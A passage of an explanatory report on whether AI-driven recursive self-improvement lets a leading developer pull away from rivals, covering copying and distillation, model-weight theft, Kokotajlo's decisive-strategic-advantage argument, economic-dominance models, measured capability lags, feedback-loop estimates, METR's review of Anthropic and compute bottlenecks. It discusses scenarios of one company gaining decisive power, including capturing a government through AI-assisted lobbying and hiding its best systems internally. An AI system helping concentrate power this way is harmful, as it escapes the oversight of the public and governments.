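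Copying an idea still takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, and the leader keeps working during those months. This delay sets a minimum for how far behind in time the follower is, and if growth is accelerating, a fixed lag in time means a widening gap in capability. Leading laboratories also get ideas from their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

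A quicker method, often loosely called distillation, is to ask the leader's model many questions and train the follower's model on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can give a follower broadly similar abilities for several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in compute but not remove it. Smaller copies also perform worse. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 80% on a mathematics competition, while a copy with nearly as many active parameters scored 73% and one with about a twenty-fifth as many scored 29%.

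A follower can close the gap at once by stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, provided it has the chips to run the model. In the r = 2 example above, a follower that stole the weights at the end of month 11 would double its capability, while with r = 1 the same theft would raise it by 9%. Faster growth therefore makes a lead more valuable to both its owner and a thief.

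Copying raises a more general objection to the idea that RSI locks in a lead. Suppose a developer trains one model, uses it to build a second, and uses the second to build a third. A follower who obtains the third model can use it to build a fourth without repeating the leader's work on the first two.

The leader doesn't have to sell the third model. It could use its best systems internally and release weaker models, narrow ones, or products made with AI. It could also limit how much outsiders use its models, because running thousands of AI researchers takes a lot of computing. These measures would hinder customers and imitators but do little to stop a thief. They would also reduce the leader's revenue, which it may need to pay for the next model.

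The objection is a good reason to doubt that a follower must stay far behind, but a much weaker reason to expect the follower to win. The leader already has the third model, so a follower who obtains it saves money but doesn't automatically gain any time. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to use the same model better or with more chips.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even in a "soft takeoff", meaning something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead was plausibly enough to conquer the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company can keep its secrets for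 a few years more easily than an economy can for decades. So a project might gain a DSA just by keeping the lead it already has.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the last step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world finds 10 ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else has, which is a three-year lead. If the world starts finding 100 a year, those 30 ideas are a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 300 to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

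He compares two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents projects that keep all their ideas to themselves. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas in-house and the other 90% come from public research that everybody can use, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

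Kokotajlo lists several factors that could offset the automatic shrinking of a lead. Hoarded ideas help only their owner, a famous leading project attracts talent and investment, a product with more users collects more data, and large companies can lobby for rules that hold back competitors. Other factors shorten a lead, since spies and leaks spread ideas and a project that won't sell its innovations may run out of money. He thinks the factors that lengthen a lead would have to be very strong to overcome the shrinking.

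The correction doesn't rule out a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company to gain one. He also quotes Paul Christiano, whose scepticism he was answering, as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. Christiano's doubts were about smaller entities such as companies, so they don't weaken the argument for governments with obedient AGI. Kokotajlo replies that a company needn't fight a government if it can gain control of one, for example through AI-assisted lobbying.

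In the discussion below the review, a reader suggested that AI might speed up research much more than it speeds up leaks, spying and job changes, which depend on people and institutions. Secrets would then last as long as they do now, but the leader would accumulate many more of them in that time. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make a DSA more likely than in past accelerations, but was unsure whether it would be enough to overcome the automatic shrinking.

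### When improvements spread between rivals

Burtsev expresses Kokotajlo's wind as a matrix with a row and a column for each operator. Each diagonal entry is an operator's own reproduction number. Each other entry measures how strongly one operator's improvements speed up another's research, relative to how quickly research gets harder for the recipient. The group as a whole amplifies improvements if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the fastest-growing pattern of improvement multiplies each cycle.

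The same arithmetic applies to the lead itself. Suppose two operators each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and a transfer of 0.3 from the other. An improvement they share grows by 10% per development cycle, since 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. A difference between them, measured on a logarithmic scale, halves each cycle, since 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Progress accelerates and the leader's advantage disappears. If each has a reproduction number of 1.2 and the transfer is only 0.1, the difference grows by 10% per cycle, since 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. So with two matched operators, a lead in capability widens when each operator's reproduction number exceeds the transfer between them by more than 1.

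Burtsev simulates three arrangements. Closed laboratories share very little, and the strongest starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1. In an open ecosystem, every operator is below 1 alone but learns a great deal from the others. In global competition, rival blocs put in more effort but learn from each other slowly and unevenly. He places AGI halfway to the limit of current research methods and superintelligence 80% of the way there. The table shows how many years after 2026 the first operator reaches each level.

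| Arrangement | Research effort (1 = reference) | Delay before improvements feed back | AGI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The open ecosystem reaches superintelligence about four years before the closed laboratories, despite 20% less research effort. If this is right, an operator that shuts out its rivals would be choosing a larger lead over faster progress of its own.

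The arrival years mean little, because Burtsev warns that all the strategic parameters are illustrative, and he set the model's speed so that AGI would arrive around 2050 without RSI, roughly in line with expert surveys. Effort, delay and sharing all change from one arrangement to the next, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The table gives only the first arrival, so it doesn't show how far behind the others are. Burtsev does report that the closed laboratories gradually drift apart as differences in their internal feedback build up.

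### RAND's model of economic dominance

A lead can also grow without any RSI. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two rival blocs and asks when a temporary head start becomes a decisive economic advantage. He means that the leader's gains produce further gains, so the income gap keeps widening and the follower can't restore the balance in time. He doesn't claim that such an advantage would bring military or political control.

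The model tracks gaps in the quality of each bloc's AI, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in its hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity. The leader gets a head start of between 3 and 24 months, which then fades. If hardware is plentiful, what happens next depends on two equations:

change in quality gap = λx × (quality gap) + β × (deployment gap)

change in deployment gap = ρ × (quality gap) + λz × (deployment gap)

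A negative λx means that imitation closes the quality gap, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. A negative λz does the same for deployment. β is how much wider use improves the AI, through data and experience, and ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use. If both λx and λz are negative, the gaps still widen when

β × ρ > λx × λz

For example, suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year, although each would close on its own. Sytsma calls this loop, in which each gap adds to the other, a development flywheel.

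Scarce hardware limits recursive self-improvement but allows another feedback loop. The leader spends its extra income on more chips and data centres, runs more AI on them, learns from that use and earns still more. The follower can't afford to match this investment, so the shortage holds it back too.

The model represents RSI as a positive λx, so a lead in quality widens itself. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn randomly from wide ranges. About a fifth of them converged, whether the head start lasted 3 months or 24. About half reached a 100-fold gap in income within 20 years. A longer head start raised that share, from 46% to 62% when investment responded quickly. So in this model the strength of the feedback determines whether the gap widens, and the length of the head start affects how extreme it becomes.

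In the model, 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap involved recursive self-improvement, and those runs took about ten years on average to reach it. The other 82 runs reached it more slowly, nearly all by reinvesting in hardware.

The overall frequencies deserve less weight, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. He draws λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight have RSI built in. That implies roughly 78% of the runs with RSI reached a 100-fold gap, against about 5% of the runs without it. This comparison is more useful than the claim that half of all runs ended in extreme dominance.

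The upper limit of 0.50 is also shaky. Sytsma assumes that automated research speeds up software progress fourfold, that half of software progress matters for AI quality in his sense, and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader after rivals have imitated it. That last fraction is close to what is in dispute. Another problem is that his calculation gives the rate at which the leader pulls away, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two match only if the leader's AI is already about 2.7 times as good, so for a smaller lead 0.50 would understate the effect he calculated.

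Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. His strongest package of measures slowed the leader's research and made it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of runs without RSI but in only about 12% of runs with it. Acting earlier raised the success rate with RSI to about 25%. A government that believed this model would have a reason to intervene before the gap became obvious, even if it had no plan to attack. But the model has only two blocs and fixed political institutions, so it leaves out coalitions that might restrain a leader.

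### Gaps measured so far

The lags that researchers can measure today are mostly a few months. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On the same index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The two comparisons overlap because many of the leading open models are Chinese.

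More recent estimates for particular skills are similar. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from its earlier estimate of six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

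These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks, whose questions developers can train on, with private ones, and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The private results may overstate the gap slightly, because private testers often run open models through outside providers whose bugs can lower the scores.

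The figures are also backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. These lags are equal only if the leader and follower improve along the same path at the same speed. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in quality every six months, the follower's doubles every twelve, and the leader's is now twice as good. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago, but the follower needs a year to reach the leader's present level. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking, because the other kind is a forecast.

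RSI could widen the capability gap between leader and follower even if the lag stayed the same length. If AI capability doubled every year, a follower seven months behind would trail by a factor of about 1.5. If it doubled every two months, the same follower would trail by a factor of about 11. The length of the lag could also change. Followers have kept up partly by copying, and publications, job changes and new training runs would still take months unless AI shortened those too. But if AI also sped up followers' research, Kokotajlo's correction implies that the lag would get shorter in months, though the capability gap might not shrink.

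Epoch AI adds that AI-run research would favour whoever can run the most copies of the best models, so the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed fixed. In April 2026 it thought the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The lags measured up to then therefore mostly come from a period when people still set the pace of research.

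Published comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. If leaders started keeping their best systems internal, perhaps to stop rivals from copying them, the measured lag could stay at four months or even fall while the real lag grew.

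## Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

AI progress accelerates on its own only if each gain in capability makes research productive enough to produce a larger gain. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers tried to estimate how large the next gain would be.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They need three estimates, but data exist for only two of them.

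The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Earlier studies found that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort also tripled, which gives a return of 1.

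The estimate of how capability responds to better algorithms comes from past models, which score about 6.5 points higher for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. Assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points.

These two estimates show how much AI must raise research productivity for each gain in AI to lead to another of the same size. Suppose one extra point on the index makes research 15% more productive. Algorithms eventually become 15% better, which adds about 15 × 0.065, or roughly one point, to the index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

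Nobody has measured that response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on its own. Studies at the time had not conclusively shown that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so each point of capability leads to about 0.6 of a further point.

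Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect the response to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the response at the end.

They also describe a way to estimate the response without asking staff. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a number for how well a smarter AI substitutes for more copies of the old one. A 2023 study implies that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a developer would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. Developers don't publish this share.

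METR had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that contributors compete to train quickly. The agent found improvements cheaply at first but stalled after spending a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding more at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's results come from a single run, but they also suggest that running more AI on a problem soon stops helping.

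### A more favourable calibration

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people end up limiting research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't increase.

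Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Each return is measured over a doubling of cumulative research effort. The return on efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles, and the return on capability is the number of times the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks doubles.

Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has been falling and gets about a 2.5-fold efficiency improvement a year. Staff at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of staff (0.86) gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

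The capability return depends on the share of AI research that AI can do, which nobody has measured in a form Tadepalli could use. He infers how that share grows from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. METR timed skilled people on 96 of its test tasks, and he uses these times to estimate how working hours divide between short and long tasks. By that estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. These figures give a capability return of 3.45.

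He then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges spanning the published evidence. In 95% of draws, the efficiency return lay between 0.45 and 2.52 and the capability return between 0.60 and 8.22. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, though he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely obstacle in his model.

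### Why the two calibrations disagree

Tadepalli agrees with Cunningham and colleagues about how hard it is to find new ideas. Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 and their return to research of 1 come from similar ratios. The two analyses differ over how much AI adds to research. Tadepalli's conditions describe where the loop is heading if trends continue, with AI eventually doing nearly all tasks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much one more point of capability adds while people still do much of the work. AI research could therefore miss the 15% threshold in 2026 and still satisfy both of Tadepalli's conditions.

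The two calibrations also use different evidence about AI's contribution. Tadepalli's uses METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring. Real research often has neither, so his estimate of the capability return is probably too high. The other calibration uses self-reports from Anthropic employees.

Changing a single input can reverse either result. The table's first three rows compare the gain in research productivity per ECI point with the gain needed, and the last four show Tadepalli's efficiency return.

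| Assumption | Estimate | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, as published | 9% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% |
| Tadepalli, as published | 1.07 | 1 |
| Research effort includes compute for experiments | 0.80 | 1 |
| Only the estimate based on the price of running AI | 1.36 | 1 |
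| Only the gains that don't depend on the scale of training | 0.10 | 1 |

The tenfold figure is one of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The threshold may also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has been growing that much faster, the return to research is below 1 and AI has to help more to compensate.

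Much of the remaining difference comes from whether compute for experiments counts as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues count it, while Tadepalli acknowledges that he leaves it out of his model. When it is included, his upper figure for the growth of effort puts the efficiency return below 1. Whether a shortage of compute will weaken the loop later is a separate question.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it. The paper's 22 authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their case for a later explosion rests on estimated returns of 1.2 to 1.9 once AI does all the research, so it assumes the automation that the 9% figure is meant to track.

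### What developers report about themselves

Anthropic publishes an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic produced the estimate by dividing its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it takes, and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

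Even an accurate figure for the share of work Claude does would measure automation rather than speed. If Claude takes over a quarter of the work but the slowest steps still depend on people, progress may hardly change, though it could speed up a great deal if Claude takes over those steps.

Counts of code have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that researchers therefore got more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

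Surveys tend to give high figures for how much AI helps. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

In an early 2025 experiment, AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first round took about 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out.

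OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. This figure measures running time, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful.

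Developers also test their models on research tasks, with mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Anthropic has also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. Its Mythos Preview model chose better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Choosing a good next step is a smaller task than planning a whole project.

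### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic reported in August that its models had not reached this threshold. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, concluding that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk and that its argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

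Anthropic then let METR's staff examine internal data and hold about fifteen interviews from August to October. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

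Faster progress doesn't prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are a new method rather than a feedback loop. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the jump in late 2025.

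If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of Anthropic's threshold. The uncertainty is much larger than that gap. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier.

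Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR took no payment from Anthropic and could state its main conclusions freely. Tom Cunningham, who led the September calibration, also works at METR, so the two results are not fully independent.

The loop could double progress and still be below the threshold. At 9% per point, one extra point of capability leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to 0.6 of that, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points. A loop of that strength would more than double the effect of new staff and chips, but progress would slow again if staff and chips stopped growing. METR's finding therefore shows that the loop is probably already speeding up progress a lot, but not that it could sustain that progress without growth in staff and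 chips.

The interviews and informal staff polls give another check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. A twelvefold gain reaches the threshold of 15% per point only if the internal model is no more than about 18 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 was already 16 points ahead, so the internal model would have to be less than two points better than Opus 4.8. The average gain since early 2025 is therefore probably below the threshold, even if the employees are right. The gain since Mythos 5 might be above it, because a doubling within five points would be enough.

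Anthropic's employees are probably wrong about a twelvefold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that overall progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast, disputing Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. If that guess is close, a real twelvefold gain would have sped up Anthropic's progress by much more than METR found.

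CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own. So far, most of the speedup has come from people using AI.

### One developer's loop against another's

A lead compounds if the leader's feedback loop is stronger than the follower's, or if both loops drive progress faster than the follower can copy the leader. Nobody has published the same measurement for two developers. Anthropic reports how much research Claude leads, while OpenAI reports how long its agents run, and we can't convert one figure into the other.

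When METR's report included models from every developer, progress since October 2025 was 1.4 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A stronger feedback loop at Anthropic could also produce this gap, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

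An important difference between two developers' feedback loops could be too small to detect. If one developer's loop returns 0.6 of each gain and a rival's returns 0.5, they multiply outside contributions by 2.5 and 2. At 0.9 and 0.8, the multipliers are 10 and 5, so the same difference of 0.1 matters much more as loops approach the threshold. METR's range for a single developer still ran from 1.3 to 3 after eleven weeks of access.

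Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring developers to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, which would allow a better estimate of each loop's strength. Developers have a reason to resist, because details that show whether one developer's loop is stronger might also help a rival strengthen its own. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

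A rival government would have even less evidence. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and much of the evidence for a sustained acceleration comes from them. Mowshowitz points out that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

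## Can chips, experiments or data stop the leader pulling away?

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's chips could supply the equivalent of millions of top human researchers or more. Leading developers now employ thousands. But researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they have used chips to train a model with it. If the workforce grows a thousandfold and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't grow, most of the new researchers may spend their time waiting for chips.

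### The ceiling

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that can partly replace each other. Let L be research labour and E the compute available for experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start, and let R be the research output they produce together:

R = (0.5 L^p + 0.5 E^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p depends on s, the elasticity of substitution, through s = 1/(1 − p). The elasticity measures how readily a developer can swap between chips and researchers. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a developer that minimises its costs raises its ratio of chips to researchers by s%.

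Suppose E stays at 1 while AI multiplies L. With s = 0.5, p is −1 and the formula becomes R = 2/(1/L + 1). As L grows, 1/L shrinks towards zero, so R approaches but never exceeds 2. With s = 0.8, p is −0.25 and R approaches 0.5^(−4), which is 16. With s = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E, which grows without limit as L grows.

| Research labour (L) | R if s = 0.5 | R if s = 0.8 | R if s = 1 | R if s = 2 |
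|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| unlimited | 2 | 16 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Even a ceiling of 16 would allow a dramatic burst of progress. But ideas would keep getting harder to find after R stopped rising, so progress would slow down, just as it does with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if s is below 1, software progress on fixed chips can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. That condition would allow an explosion with human researchers alone, and they consider it fairly implausible.

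In the earlier example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, whether progress accelerates depends on s. If s is above 1, the exponent r is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If s is exactly 1, labour contributes half as much, so r is 0.85 and progress slows, even though R has no ceiling. If s is below 1, r falls towards 0.5 as chips become the constraint.

The ceiling also depends on the formula's weights, which are 0.5 each only for convenience. With s = 0.8, a weight of one-third on experiments gives a ceiling of 81, and a weight of two-thirds gives a ceiling of 5. In principle, spending indicates the weights, because a developer that minimises costs spends more on whichever input adds more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If most of the rest pays for experiments, the ceiling at s = 0.8 is probably closer to 5 than to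 the 16 that equal weights give.

### Trying to measure s

Whitfill and Wu estimated s from 27 yearly observations of headcount, pay, chip rental prices and compute at four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the developers used far more of it per employee. If a small change in relative prices led to a large change in the mix of compute and labor, the two must be easy to swap.

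Their baseline estimate is s = 2.58, which means that researchers and chips replace each other easily and there is no ceiling. But larger models may need larger experiments, so they also tried replacing chips with the number of experiments near the size of the latest models that a developer could run. They calculated this by dividing the developer's research compute by its training compute. The estimate then drops to −0.10. In theory s can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, a value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

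The same history supports both answers. Computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, but models grew so much that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive relative to those wages.

The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every developer in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this comes close to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which undermines the second estimate in particular. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Being wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't affect the estimate of s,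 but a change in the true ratio over the decade would.

The baseline estimate is also less solid than it looks. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 under another way of calculating chip prices. The second figure is below 1, though the difference is within the margin of error. If 0.89 were correct, it would imply a ceiling of about 325. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, which seems generous for this one. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

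Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour. An even cheaper option would be for developers to ask their managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, the compute, or both.

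### Getting more from the same chips

Sceptics of a software-only explosion often borrow values of s from other industries. Economists' estimates imply ceilings from about 2 to about 100, and a figure for American manufacturing that researchers at Epoch AI have used implies 5 or 6. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues against relying on these numbers here, because they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two and sceptics extrapolate them over many orders of magnitude. The numbers also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everybody at a developer were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

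Davidson adds that estimates of s tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise production around whichever inputs have become cheap. Factories take years to do this, but he thinks fast-thinking AGIs might reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

He also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. With a ceiling of 10, trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make software progress more than ten times as fast as it is today. He guesses that the ceiling is at least about 30, based on his sense, partly from talking to AI researchers, of what abundant labour could do. He admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. He thinks the exact value matters little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But by the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour already multiplies research output by about 10 under his lowest ceiling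 and by 32 with no ceiling.

His most important argument is that research depends on experiments rather than chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so R doubles whatever s is. The ceiling disappears, and acceleration again depends only on whether λ is larger than β.

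More efficient software lets a developer run more useful experiments on the same chips only if experiments on models of a given ability stay informative. If developers need to test ideas on models near the size of their latest ones, it doesn't help, because the latest models also use the same chips more efficiently. Davidson replies that, by this argument, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. Training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, but progress didn't slow.

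That is good evidence that near-frontier experiments weren't the scarcest input while people did the research, but much weaker evidence about a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers. If labour was the scarce input, a fall in the number of large experiments would have gone unnoticed, and a shortage of them would show up only once labour became plentiful.

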